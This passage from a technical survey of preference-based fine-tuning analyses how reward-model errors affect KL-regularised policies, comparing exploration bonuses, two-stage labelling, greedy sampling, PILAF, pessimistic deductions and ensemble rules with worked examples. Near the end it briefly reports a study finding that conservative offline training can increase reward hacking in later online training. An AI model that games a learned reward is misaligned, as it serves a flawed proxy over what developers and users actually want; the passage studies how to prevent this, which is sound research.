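Li and colleagues tested the repair in three rounds of DPO, with a reward model in place of human annotators. Under KL, the bonus raised the win rate against the starting model from plain DPO's 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0% for Mistral, depending on the version, and from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0% for Llama-3-8B. The versions differ from each other by about as much as the weakest one differs from plain DPO. On AlpacaEval, a general test with GPT-4 as judge, one version scored below plain DPO.

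A second experiment used only mathematics problems on which exploration should matter most, 12,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed to solve in two attempts. A program checked the answers. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the model trained with DPO solved 56.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with about 62% for the models trained with each version of the bonus.

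### Two batches of comparisons

The two-stage method, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no bonus. Annotators first compare m pairs of responses from the reference policy. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons and computes the policy that is optimal under that model. Annotators then compare n pairs from this intermediate policy, and the developer fits a reward model to both batches to determine the final policy.

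The first batch only has to make the reward error smaller than 1/η on every response. This threshold does not depend on the desired final gap ε, so the coverage coefficient D² affects only the first batch's size m, which is of order η²D². The intermediate policy then covers the responses that matter, so the second batch's size n is only of order η/ε.

The total number of comparisons is the sum of the two sample sizes. At η = 4, with a coverage coefficient of 100 and a target gap of 0.001, the method needs 1,600 + 4,000 = 5,600 comparisons, ignoring constants, the reward range and the size of the reward class. A bound in which the coverage coefficient multiplies the leading term gives 400,000.

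The intermediate policy may perform badly. An error just below 1/η allows a gap of up to 1/(2η), or 0.125 at η = 4, which is more than twice the attainable improvement of 0.054 in the example. This is acceptable for a policy that only writes responses for annotators, but not for one that serves users while learning. By contrast, the regret bounds for optimism cover the policies used during learning.

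The method fails when the reference policy almost never produces a good response. The coverage coefficient for a response with probability p is about 1/p, so a response that appears once in a thousand answers needs a first batch on the order of 16,000 comparisons at η = 4 and 400,000 at η = 20. Nobody can compute D² for a neural reward model, but a developer can check the condition that D² is meant to ensure. The first batch is large enough once the reward's standard error on the intermediate policy's responses, estimated from the feature covariance for example, is well below 1/η. In the three-response example, 290 comparisons between reference responses reduce C's standard error to 0.25, which is 1/η.

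The approach is attractive in practice because it needs only two rounds of labelling. Hybrid methods that begin with a fixed dataset and continue online need many rounds. According to Zhao and colleagues, the number of rounds grows with the number of possible responses.

### Sampling without a bonus

Greedy sampling treats the learned reward as correct. In each round, annotators compare a response from the optimal policy for the current reward estimate with one from the reference policy. The learner then refits the reward and recomputes the policy. Wu et al. (2025) prove that the method's regret is of order e^η · d · log(NT/δ), so it grows with T as slowly as the regret of optimistic methods.

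In ordinary bandit problems this approach can fail completely, because the greedy choice is a single action and the learner may never try the others. The KL penalty prevents this because it never reduces a response's probability to zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy can make a response more common or rarer by at most a factor of e^η. If the reward model mistakenly scores B as low as the worthless C in the example, the policy still gives B 17% of the time. The other response in each pair comes from the reference policy, so 37% of the pairs compare B with something else, and the mistake soon shows up in the data.

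The proof uses both limits to replace the unknown policy on the path with the policies that supplied the data, which introduces a factor of e^η. This factor is 2.7 at η = 1, 55 at η = 4 and 22,000 at η = 10, whereas the corresponding factor for optimism is η. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at η = 1, which hardly tests the effect of this factor.

A worked example shows the dependence on η. Suppose one response in a million from the reference policy has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. A greedy learner that starts from the reference policy needs about 500,000 comparisons to see the good response once. At η = 4 this doesn't matter, because even the best policy would give that response only 0.005% of the time, and the attainable improvement is 0.00001. The attainable improvement is 0.002 at η = 10 and 0.31 at η = 20, and a learner that never finds the response misses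 all of that improvement. Finding the response becomes important when η times its advantage in reward reaches the logarithm of one over its reference probability, here about 14. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that passive exploration can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with η.

Another result explains why good policies are also good sources of data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, measure how well a policy π covers the best policy by the average of π\*/π over the best policy's responses. The value is 1 if the two agree. For rewards between 0 and R, they prove that it is at most

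1 + η · k(e^(2ηR)) · ( J(π\*) − J(π) ),

where k(z) = (z−1)²/(z − 1 − log z), which is close to z when z is large. As the gap shrinks, the coverage approaches 1. Nothing similar holds without a penalty, since a policy that always gives a nearly optimal response may never give the optimal one. For the policy trained with C overrated by 0.5, the bound is 11.6 and the actual value is 1.15. Because k grows exponentially with η, the bound is useless for weak penalties. Huang and colleagues use the result to choose among policies trained on existing, imperfect reward models. They let the one with the highest value write responses early in training.

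Greedy sampling also works without the Bradley–Terry assumption. Annotators may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent. The target is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to win comparisons, each subject to the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues obtain logarithmic regret in this setting, compared with the order √T they report for the earlier optimistic method.

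### Matching the comparisons to the curvature

As in the linear case, a comparison between responses whose rewards differ by g has a weight of σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is small when g is large. T-PILAF, the theoretical version of the PILAF method that Feng and colleagues introduced, corrects for this. From the current policy π and its reward r it builds two variants,

π⁺(a) = π(a) · exp( r(a) ) / Z⁺ and π⁻(a) = π(a) · exp( −r(a) ) / Z⁻.

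Annotators compare a response from π⁺ and one from π⁻ with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), and otherwise compare two responses from π. The training loss weights each prompt in proportion to 1 + Z⁺Z⁻.

These probabilities follow from the identity

1 / ( σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) ) = 2 + e^g + e^(−g).

In the sum 2 + exp(r(a) − r(b)) + exp(r(b) − r(a)), pairs drawn from π contribute the 2. Pairs that combine π⁺ with π⁻ contribute the two exponentials, because the product of their probabilities contains exp(r(a) − r(b)). Pairs with a large reward difference therefore appear more often, by exactly the factor that offsets their lower information. The average information per comparison is then proportional to the covariance of the reward gradients under π, which at π = π\* is proportional to the curvature of the regularised value.

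The gap's distribution then does not depend on the true reward. Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons n grows large relative to the number of parameters d, the gap exceeds a constant times d(1+t)/n with probability at most exp( −(d/2)(t − log(1+t)) ) for any positive t. Language models have billions of parameters, and Feng and colleagues trained on 161,000 prompts, so the bound does not apply directly to their experiment.

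They also show that each step of DPO on these pairs moves the model, to first order, in the direction that increases the true regularised value fastest. An ordinary DPO step depends on differences between win probabilities, but the extra pairs turn these into differences between rewards, on which the value depends.

Feng and colleagues call the scheme optimal, but matching the curvature does not minimise the expected gap. In the first table of this section, drawing both responses from the best policy never gave the smallest expected gap. Its advantage is that the expected gap does not depend on the reward, whereas under reference sampling it can grow without limit.

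The two variants noticeably reduce the number of comparisons needed only if the rewards are spread out. Under the closed form, π⁺ is the optimal policy at η + 1 and π⁻ is the optimal policy at η − 1. In the three-response example, π⁺ gives B 68% of the time, π⁻ 53% and π\* 61%, and the reduction is negligible. For two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 3, T-PILAF needs about 40% fewer comparisons than drawing both responses from the policy, because it seldom pairs a response with itself.

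Feng and colleagues simplify the scheme for language models and call the result PILAF. They replace the Z factors with 1, so half of the pairs contain one response from π⁺ and one from π⁻, and they sample from these variants token by token. With β = 1/η, the next-token scores under π⁺ are (1+β) times the policy's scores minus β times the reference model's. Generating each pair of tokens takes three forward passes instead of two, and the number of labels is unchanged.

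The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B with η = 10 and prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model Skywork-Reward-8B replaced the human annotators. Iterative DPO generates a large batch of responses in each round and trains on them, while online DPO generates new responses at every training step. Vanilla sampling draws both responses from the current policy. Best of 8 draws eight responses and picks the ones that score highest and lowest under the policy's own implicit reward. The hybrid method pairs a current response with a reference response and changes the loss.

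| Method | Iterative: reward | KL | Value | Online: reward | KL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The value is the reward minus a tenth of the KL divergence. For the hybrid method online, the paper reports −8.96, which does not match its reward and KL figures, but this does not change the ranking.

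PILAF reached the highest value in both settings. In the iterative setting, it matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as roughly 40% less training time. PILAF stays closer to the reference model than vanilla sampling does, and the resulting smaller penalty accounts for 1.02 points of its 1.38-point lead in the iterative setting and 0.61 of its 0.69-point lead online. Developers who use the penalty only for stability therefore gain much less from PILAF.

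The evidence for PILAF has limits that favour the method. The model that stood in for human annotators both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so its labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula and were correct by definition. Human annotators disagree and make mistakes that no single reward explains. The table gives one number per method, with no error bars. In the iterative setting, all methods started from the same model after a first round of vanilla sampling, because PILAF is identical to vanilla sampling while the policy still equals the reference.

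The hybrid method came second in the iterative setting and last in the online setting, although pairing the two policies was the most efficient option in the three-response calculation. That calculation assumed that the responses had similar rewards. Once the policy has improved by several points, annotators nearly always prefer its response to the reference model's, so the comparison provides little information. The changed loss may also have contributed.

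### Sampling by the derivative

For penalties other than KL, errors matter most under the sensitivity distribution π′ rather than under the policy. Wu and colleagues (2026) build a sampler by multiplying π′ by exp(r) and exp(−r) to form π⁺ and π⁻, then mixing these with π′ in the same way. They also multiply each prompt's weight in the loss by T̄, so prompts on which the policy is more sensitive count for more. Under KL, the sampler is T-PILAF.

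The guarantee again holds in the limit as the number of rounds T grows. The gap exceeds a multiple of d(1+t)/T with probability at most exp(−(d/2)(t − log(1+t))), where the multiple is proportional to η and to the constant M. Wu and colleagues describe this expression as the probability that the gap stays below the threshold, but according to their formula it is an upper bound on the probability that the gap exceeds the threshold. With 25 parameters and t = 1, the bound is 2.2%. The method does not have to compute U, and it did better than optimism in their simulations.

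Wu and colleagues give a different reason from Feng and colleagues for including π⁺ and π⁻. A badly wrong reward estimate can make h′ almost zero for a good response, so annotators would hardly ever see that response if all samples came from π′. According to Wu and colleagues, π⁺ covers responses that the model may have overrated, and π⁻ covers those it may have underrated.

The protection is weak, because with rewards between 0 and 1 neither variant can produce a response more than e ≈ 2.7 times as often as π′ does. In the three-response example with forward KL at η = 20, if the reward model scores B and C equally, the trained policy produces B 6.4% of the time. The weight falls with the square of the probability ratio, so π′ produces B only 1.0% of the time, and π⁻ raises this to 1.2%. The reference policy produces B 30% of the time, so taking one response in some of the pairs from it,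 as greedy sampling does, would correct the mistake much sooner. The theorem does not settle the matter, because it describes a learner whose estimate is already close to the truth.

Sampling from π′ is difficult for long texts, and Wu and colleagues suggest a token-by-token approximation like PILAF's. For the chi-squared mixture, the developer can sample from π′ exactly by drawing responses from the trained policy and keeping each one with probability 1/(1+2u), where u is the ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. On average, at most a third of the responses are kept, so the developer has to generate at least three for each one that annotators see. This method doesn't work for forward KL, because its weight per unit of probability is u, which has no upper limit.

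### Matching the procedure to the budget

The number of labelling rounds is often the tightest constraint. With a single round, the responses have to come from the reference policy or another existing model, which is reasonable when the penalty is strong, as the 580 comparisons in the first table illustrate. With two rounds, the two-stage method is suitable, and labelling of the first batch should continue until the standard error on the intermediate policy's responses is well below 1/η. If the labels run out before then, a second batch from the intermediate policy is not covered by the guarantee.

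With many rounds, the choice depends on η times the range of the rewards. When this product is about 4 or less, greedy sampling with one response from the reference policy uses little compute and gives up little performance. PILAF becomes worthwhile when rewards differ by several points and a label costs more than the extra generation. When people label long answers, the label nearly always costs more, since PILAF adds one forward pass for every two that greedy sampling uses.

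When the product is large and good responses may be rare, no procedure without a bonus has a useful guarantee. If the reward model is linear in fixed features, a developer can compute the exact optimistic bonus with one matrix multiplication per response. If it is a fully trained neural network, the options are a value-based bonus with a fixed zero point or the General Exploratory Bonus, and neither has a regret bound that covers the form used in practice. Using a lower η in the first rounds and raising it later also helps, because it keeps the intermediate policies close to the data while the reward error is still large.

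## Setting the degree of caution when the data are fixed

A developer who has spent the labelling budget, or who is using somebody else's dataset, cannot collect more labels for the responses that matter most, but can still change how much weight training gives the learned reward. Lowering η reduces that weight for all responses, which helps little when the errors are uneven. In the three-response example, the reward model overrates the worthless response C by 0.5, and the gap at η = 4 is 0.046. Training with a smaller η reduces the gap, still measured with the original penalty, to 0.039 at best.

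Pessimism instead lowers the reward of each response by an amount that grows with its uncertainty, and then optimises the policy as usual. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis of f-divergences, give a version for numerical ratings of the reference policy's responses:

1. Fit the reward model to the ratings by least squares.
2. For every response, compute the deduction c · D(x,a). The multiplier c shrinks like 1/√n with n ratings. D² is the coverage coefficient for this response alone, which limits how far its squared error can exceed the average on the data.
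3. Subtract the deduction from the learned reward and apply the closed form for the KL penalty.

If the reward model keeps a separate score for each response to a single prompt, D is 1/√π₀(a), so rarer responses receive larger penalties. For a linear reward model, D is proportional to the standard error. The table shows the procedure applied to the example with c = 0.16.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
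| Learned reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deduction | 0.207 | 0.292 | 0.506 |
| Lowered reward | −0.007 | 0.208 | −0.006 |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 0.311 | 0.517 | 0.172 |
| Policy trained on the lowered reward | 0.426 | 0.503 | 0.071 |
| Best policy | 0.366 | 0.607 | 0.027 |

The gap falls from 0.046 to 0.010, and the share of the attainable improvement lost to the error falls from 85% to 18%. Training with the deduction does worse than ordinary training when the reward model is right. If the model had scored C correctly, the same deductions would have produced a gap of 0.005, or 10% of the attainable improvement, instead of no gap.

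### Why it helps to underestimate

The gap under the KL penalty is at most η times the mean squared reward error under some policy on the path from π\* to π̂. Nobody knows which policy it is, so the older analysis needed data that covered all of them. Pessimism removes this difficulty because, with high probability, it makes the reward error Δ negative or zero for every response.

Along the path, the mean squared error changes at the rate

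d/ds E_s[Δ²] = η · Cov_s( Δ², Δ ).

When Δ is never positive, Δ² is largest where Δ is lowest, so the covariance cannot be positive. The mean squared error therefore falls along the path and is largest at its start, which gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ η · E_π\*[Δ²].

Training moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model underrates most, so those errors become rarer. The result for optimism is the opposite, with the largest mean squared error at the trained policy.

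The bound can fail if the condition on the sign isn't met. With C overrated by 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.027, less than the actual gap of 0.046. With C underrated by 0.5, the right-hand side is still 0.027 but the gap is only 0.004, so the bound holds. For the lowered rewards in the table, the bound is 0.27, which is very loose, mostly because it counts the part of the deduction that all three responses share, which doesn't affect the policy.

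### Covering one policy instead of all

Because the error now counts only under the best policy, the data have to be informative about the responses that this policy gives. Zhao and colleagues measure this with D²_π\*, the average of D² over the best policy's responses. Their algorithm reaches a gap of ε, for small enough ε, with on the order of

η · D²_π\* · log N / ε

ratings, where N is the covering number of the reward class. The 2024 analysis had the largest D² of any response in place of the average. Older analyses of pessimism required only coverage of the best policy, but they added up the deductions without squaring them and so needed on the order of 1/ε² samples.

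In the example, D²_π\* is 2.9 and the largest D² is 10. The difference grows when a bad response is rare. If the reference policy gave C 0.1% of the time and B 39.9%, the largest D² would be 1,000 but D²_π\* would be 2.5, since the best policy makes C rarer still. When the rare response is the good one, D²_π\* is proportionally much closer to the largest D². With B at 1% in the reference policy and η = 20, the best policy gives B 82% of the time, D²_π\* is 82 and the largest D² is 100.

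For a linear reward model, D²_π\* equals the number of features if the best policy and the reference policy are the same, and it rises as the best policy moves towards combinations of features that are rare in the data. The coefficient can be very large for a model that scores every text separately, because it is then the sum of the ratios π\*/π₀ over all possible texts.

Zhao and colleagues also show that no method can avoid dependence on coverage. Let C^π\* be the largest ratio π\*(a|x)/π₀(a|x). For any η above 2.8 and any limit C\* between 2 and e^(η/4), there is a problem with C^π\* ≤ C\* on which every method needs at least of order

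min( η/ε , 1/ε² ) · C\* · log N

samples. The upper and lower bounds do not quite meet, because D²_π\* and C^π\* are different quantities and neither is within a constant factor of the other in general. On an easy problem D²_π\* can be the smaller one, and the algorithm then needs fewer samples than the lower bound, which describes the hardest problems. Zhao and colleagues extend both results to comparisons, with a version of D² suited to pairs.

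The multiplier c that guarantees an underestimate is much larger than a practitioner would choose. It is roughly given by c² = 128 · log(2N/δ) / (3n), where N is the number of candidate reward functions, n is the number of ratings and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, it takes about 29,000 ratings of this one prompt to bring c down to the 0.16 used in the table. If each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the deduction is then 27 times the standard error of the response's average rating.

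### Penalties that need no deduction

The need for pessimism depends on the penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that neither pessimism nor coverage is necessary if the function f that defines the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere. The exact formula for the gap under a general penalty leads to this result in two steps. It integrates η · s · T̄_s · Var_π′_s(Δ) along the path, where π′ is the sensitivity distribution and T̄ the total sensitivity. A variance is never larger than a mean square, and T̄ · E_π′[Δ²] is the sum of π₀(a) · h′ · Δ(a)² over responses. Since h′ = 1/f″(u), it is at most 1/α, so at every point of the path

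T̄_s · Var_π′_s(Δ) ≤ (1/α) · E_π₀[Δ²].

The right-hand side does not depend on s, and the integral of s from 0 to 1 is one half. Therefore

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2α) · E_π₀[Δ²].

Zhao and colleagues' own derivation gives the same bound without the factor of one half. Only the reference policy appears on the right, and the ratings come from that policy, so the ordinary guarantee for least squares is enough. The required sample size is of order η log N / (αε), and they prove a lower bound of the same order. Their algorithm fits the reward and optimises, with no deduction. (The printed version adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, an evident misprint.)

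The chi-squared mixture from the section on sensitivity has f″(u) = 1/u + 2, so α = 2. In the example, E_π₀[Δ²] is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and at η = 4 the factor η/(2α) is 1, so the bound is 0.025. The mixture's gap of 0.015 is within this bound, but the KL gap of 0.046 exceeds it. KL is not strongly convex, so no positive α works for it. Using α = 1, the value of KL's f″ at the reference policy, would give a bound of 0.05, which would seem to hold for KL. But if C were overrated by 1, the same α would give a bound of 0.2, while the KL gap would be 0.38.

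The contrast is sharper for rarer responses. If C appears once in 10,000 reference responses and the model overrates it by 3, the bound for the mixture at η = 4 is 0.0009. Under KL, the trained policy gives C 79% of the time and the gap is 2.0.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing coverage term to the strength of the penalty, which keeps both the best and the trained policy close to the reference. A developer who wants the policy to move further has to raise η, which also raises the sample size. When B has a reference probability of 1%, the shift that requires η = 20 under KL requires η ≈ 545 under the pure chi-squared penalty (u − 1)². The sample size therefore still depends on coverage through η, because the η needed under the chi-squared penalty is roughly proportional to the largest ratio π/π₀ the policy has to reach. With α = 2, the chi-squared penalty still has the smaller leading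 term, 273 against 20 × 82 = 1,640 for KL, but the two gaps refer to different penalties and are not directly comparable.

### How large the deduction should be

The multiplier above comes from a worst-case proof. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a specific deduction from the penalty weight. They describe the reward of a response by a probability distribution p instead of a single number and imagine an adversary who may replace p by a worse distribution Q, at a price of (1/η) · KL(Q‖p). The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

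r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + (1/η) · KL(Q‖p) }.

This is the RLHF objective with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form. The adversary chooses Q in proportion to p · exp(−ηr), and substituting it back gives

r̃ = −(1/η) · log E_p[ exp(−ηr) ].

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectation is exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2), and the effective reward is

r̃ = μ − ησ²/2.

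C has a learned reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0. If the standard deviation is 0.5, as large as the error, and η = 4, the formula returns the true reward. If A and B carry no uncertainty, the trained policy is then exactly π\*.

The same deduction applied to B would do harm, since underrating B by 0.5 costs 0.100, whereas underrating C never costs more than 0.007.

The formula ties the deduction to η by choice. Hahami and colleagues set the weights of the policy's penalty and the adversary's penalty equal for simplicity, but they point out that the two weights play different roles and need not be equal.

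As data accumulate, the deduction in Zhao and colleagues' algorithm shrinks in proportion to the standard error σ, and the Gaussian deduction shrinks in proportion to σ². At η = 4, one standard error and the Gaussian deduction, ησ²/2, are both 0.5 when σ = 0.5, but they are 0.1 and 0.02 when σ = 0.1. The Gaussian deduction quickly becomes small where the data are good, but it does not ensure that the reward is an underestimate, so the guarantee under single-policy coverage does not apply to it.

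### Rules for combining an ensemble

Coste and colleagues proposed three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models: average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract λ times their variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the effective reward when p is the set of scores from the ensemble. The effective reward approaches the average as η approaches zero, and the lowest score as η grows without limit. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the variance penalty with λ = η/2.

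The table shows the rules for ten reward models, eight of which give a response 0.6 while two give it 0.1.

| η | Average | Full formula | Variance penalty, λ = η/2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −1.72 | 0.10 |

Under a strong penalty the choice of rule hardly matters, except that taking the lowest score is far too cautious. Under a weak penalty the variance rule gives a value below every member's score, which nothing in the ensemble justifies. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula depends heavily on a single low score when η is large and on average deducts too little. A variance estimated from five members is also noisy. Taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging if the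 ensemble is small or its members are alike, because it ignores all the other scores.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule without a separate reward model. It trains several policies by DPO, each of which implies a reward, (1/η) · log(π/π₀). To remove offsets between policies, the method subtracts from each implied reward its average over responses in the data that policy was not trained on. It then takes the minimum across policies.

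### Independence and calibration

The effective reward treats each response separately, as if the adversary could make all of the policy's responses turn out badly at once. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over ten responses whose errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the policy's average reward has a standard deviation of 0.16. At η = 4 the formula deducts 0.5, but it would deduct 0.05 if applied to the average reward. Shared errors cause a different problem. If the reward model overrates two paraphrases by the same unknown amount, the difference between their true rewards is known, and a larger deduction for one of them would change the policy for no reason.

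The standard deviation in the formula must also match the actual error. The deduction is proportional to its square, so an estimate half as large as it should be gives a quarter of the deduction. The five reward models in the section on estimating the error all overrated C by about 0.5, but their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.034. At η = 4, the deduction would be 0.002 when it should be about 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest training reward models on how confident annotators are instead of only on their choices, since the usual loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. Confidence ratings would improve calibration, except where annotators are confidently wrong.

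### Penalising movement towards uncertain responses

In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) change the penalty but not the reward. They first measure how much reward models trained on the same data disagree. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze it, and trained ten output layers on top of it. On four sets of test prompts, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3, a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. A difference of 1.7 points raises the predicted probability of a win from 50% to 85%. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied across the ten, so the disagreement was not only due to offsets.

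The design makes the figure hard to interpret. All ten models share the frozen network, so their disagreement does not reflect errors that the network causes. Some of the disagreement may also come from the output layers' random starting weights rather than from the data. Those layers trained for only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001, and the optimiser normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step. No weight can therefore have moved much more than 0.02, which may be no larger than its starting value.

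Banerjee and Gopalan multiply the log ratio in the KL penalty by the variance of the response's reward, so that moving probability towards or away from an uncertain response is penalised more. They define a method's risk as the probability, over draws of the reward model, that the trained policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. For a penalty based on squared changes in probability, they prove that weighting by the variance never increases this risk, assuming that the reward estimates are Gaussian and centred on the true reward.

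The earlier version of the paper gives the optimal policy under the weighted KL penalty as π₀ · exp( r̂/(βσ²) ) up to normalisation, where β here is the multiplier of the constraint. This formula is correct only if all variances are equal, because otherwise adding 5 to every reward would change the policy. The revised version, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, subtracts a variance-weighted average c from the rewards and uses the score (r̂ − c)/σ². In the three-response example, with variances of 0.05 for A and B and 0.25 for C, the scores are −3.3, 2.7 and 0.5. C therefore gains a fifth as much as B, whereas the two would gain equally without the weighting.

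A variance-weighted penalty keeps uncertain responses about as frequent as they are under the reference policy, whether the learned reward is high or low, whereas pessimism makes them rarer.

The 2024 experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens. It trained 40 policies for each method and used a larger reward model to evaluate them.

| | Mean score | Variance across policies |
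|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Variance-weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The cautious policies vary much less, but they keep only a fifth of the improvement. If the scores are roughly normal, they have about a 39% chance of scoring below the reference's mean, compared with 27% for ordinary training. Their chance of scoring more than 0.2 below it is lower, at about 2% compared with 8%.

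The revised version has stronger tests. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 responses and equal reference probabilities, the weighted method had a risk of 5% to 7%, compared with 16% to 19% for the unweighted one. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the reward made no difference, and subtracting the whole variance roughly doubled the risk. The variance of a response was unrelated to its true reward in these simulations, so penalising uncertain responses pushed the policy in an arbitrary direction. A separate test varied the number of reward models used to estimate the variance. With five models the risk was 2.3%, compared with 3.4% for ignoring uncertainty, but with three it was 5.2%. The advantage also disappeared when all variances were equal.

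Banerjee and Gopalan then trained Qwen2.5-7B with 20 reward models. Each model served as the reward in some of the runs, while the other 19 supplied the variance. A separate model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward.

| Risk of doing worse than the reference | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 2 | KL limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 27% | 46% | 62% |
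| Variance-weighted score | 7% | 6% | 5% |

This is a large reduction, and caution should help a lot here because the reward models agreed with the human preferences only 58.6% of the time. The variance penalty had little chance to help, because a λ of 0.1 corresponds to η = 0.2 under Hahami and colleagues' formula, far below the η = 10 of the PILAF experiments. The risk also counts how often a policy falls below the reference, but not how much the others gain.

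With five reward models, the weighted method's risk rose to between 15% and 22%. Ordinary training does not use the variance, but its risk also rose, from 28% to 48% at the tightest limit, so part of the rise must have another cause. The theorem does not cover the experiment, as the revised version acknowledges. The proof needs steps so small that no response's probability could reach zero, which is impossible for whole texts, and the method trains with an ordinary KL penalty and one average c per batch.

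### What caution gives up

Because the regularised value is linear in the reward, a developer who has a well-calibrated distribution for each reward and wants the highest expected value should use the means and deduct nothing. Hahami and colleagues start from a Bayesian position and derive the same formula with the opposite sign, μ + ησ²/2 in the Gaussian case. A developer needs a further reason to make a deduction, such as disliking losses more than missed gains.

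A more common reason for caution is that the learned reward is not a calibrated mean. Maximum likelihood does not lower a high score that is based on little data. Suppose that response C's score of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.5, and that experience with similar rare responses suggests rewards around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Combining the two gives an expected reward of 0.1. This deduction of 0.4 depends on an estimate of how good rare responses usually are, and it would be wrong for prompts on which the best answers are rare.

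On such prompts pessimism can lose nearly all of the improvement. Suppose the reference policy again gives B 1% of the time, η = 20, and the reward model is exactly right. With c = 0.16, the deduction for B is 1.6, so the trained policy answers A almost every time and loses 88% of the attainable improvement.

Theory also offers an alternative without deductions. Wu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on greedy sampling, prove that a policy optimised directly against the fitted reward reaches a gap of ε with

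6η · e^(2η+1) · C₀ · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C₀ measures how well the dataset covers the reference policy and is 1 if the two match. The order in ε is the same as with pessimism. With a million candidate functions, δ = 5% and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 200,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 330 million at η = 4. They present the simpler computation as the main advantage, since pessimism can require solving an optimisation problem at every step.

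The exponential factor reflects what can happen while errors are still large. Once every error is well below 1/η, the quadratic formula (η/2) · Var_π\*(Δ) also holds for the greedy policy, so its expected gap already depends only on errors weighted by the best policy. A deduction can then only increase the expected gap. In the three-response example with η = 4 and numerical ratings, deducting one standard error increases the gap by 9%, deducting two increases it by 35%, and deducting the 27 in the worst-case guarantee would make it about 67 times as large.

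The case for pessimism is stronger for tasks with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies a method that estimates the value of each action step by step in a task of H steps. Without pessimism, the upper bound on the sample size contains a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)), about 160,000 for three steps at η = 1. Pessimism removes this factor and keeps the order 1/ε. Because these are upper bounds, the method without pessimism may need fewer samples than its bound suggests. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is necessary at large temperatures, where the penalty is strong. For forward KL, the argument that the squared error falls along the path no longer holds, but *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026)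 uses the underestimated reward in a different way and again obtains 1/ε with coverage of the best policy alone.

Experiments with language models support moderate caution. Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts, using the average score of a LoRA ensemble minus its standard deviation as the reward. Averaging alone did not prevent over-optimisation. Subtracting the standard deviation lowered the reward model's score but raised the score from the larger model that had labelled the data, and it reduced the KL divergence from the reference policy.

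*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that training reasoning models more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking when they are later trained online against a reward model. This is contrary to the usual assumption that a policy kept closer to the reference is safer to train further. The reward came from three bootstrapped models of 1.7 billion parameters, which also supplied the uncertainty estimate, so errors common to all three would not have shown up as uncertainty.

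A developer with fixed data can judge how much the Gaussian deduction matters for each response by comparing the standard error of its reward with 1/η. If the standard error is much smaller than 1/η, the deduction is a small fraction of the standard error and hardly changes the policy. If it is larger, the deduction exceeds half the standard error and grows with its square. When many of the responses that look best have standard errors above 1/η, a modest deduction protects against the worst outcomes but may also steer the policy away from the best answers, and the developer cannot tell from the fixed data which is happening.

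## Adding the errors made in training the policy

The formulas so far describe π̂, the policy that exactly maximises the regularised value under the learned reward. Real training stops at some other policy, π_T. Its overestimate is still the average reward error over its own responses, E_π_T[Δ]. By the KL identity for the gap, its suboptimality gap is

J(π\*) − J(π_T) = [ J(π\*) − J(π̂) ] + (1/η) · KL( π_T ‖ π̂ ) + E_π_T[Δ] − E_π̂[Δ].

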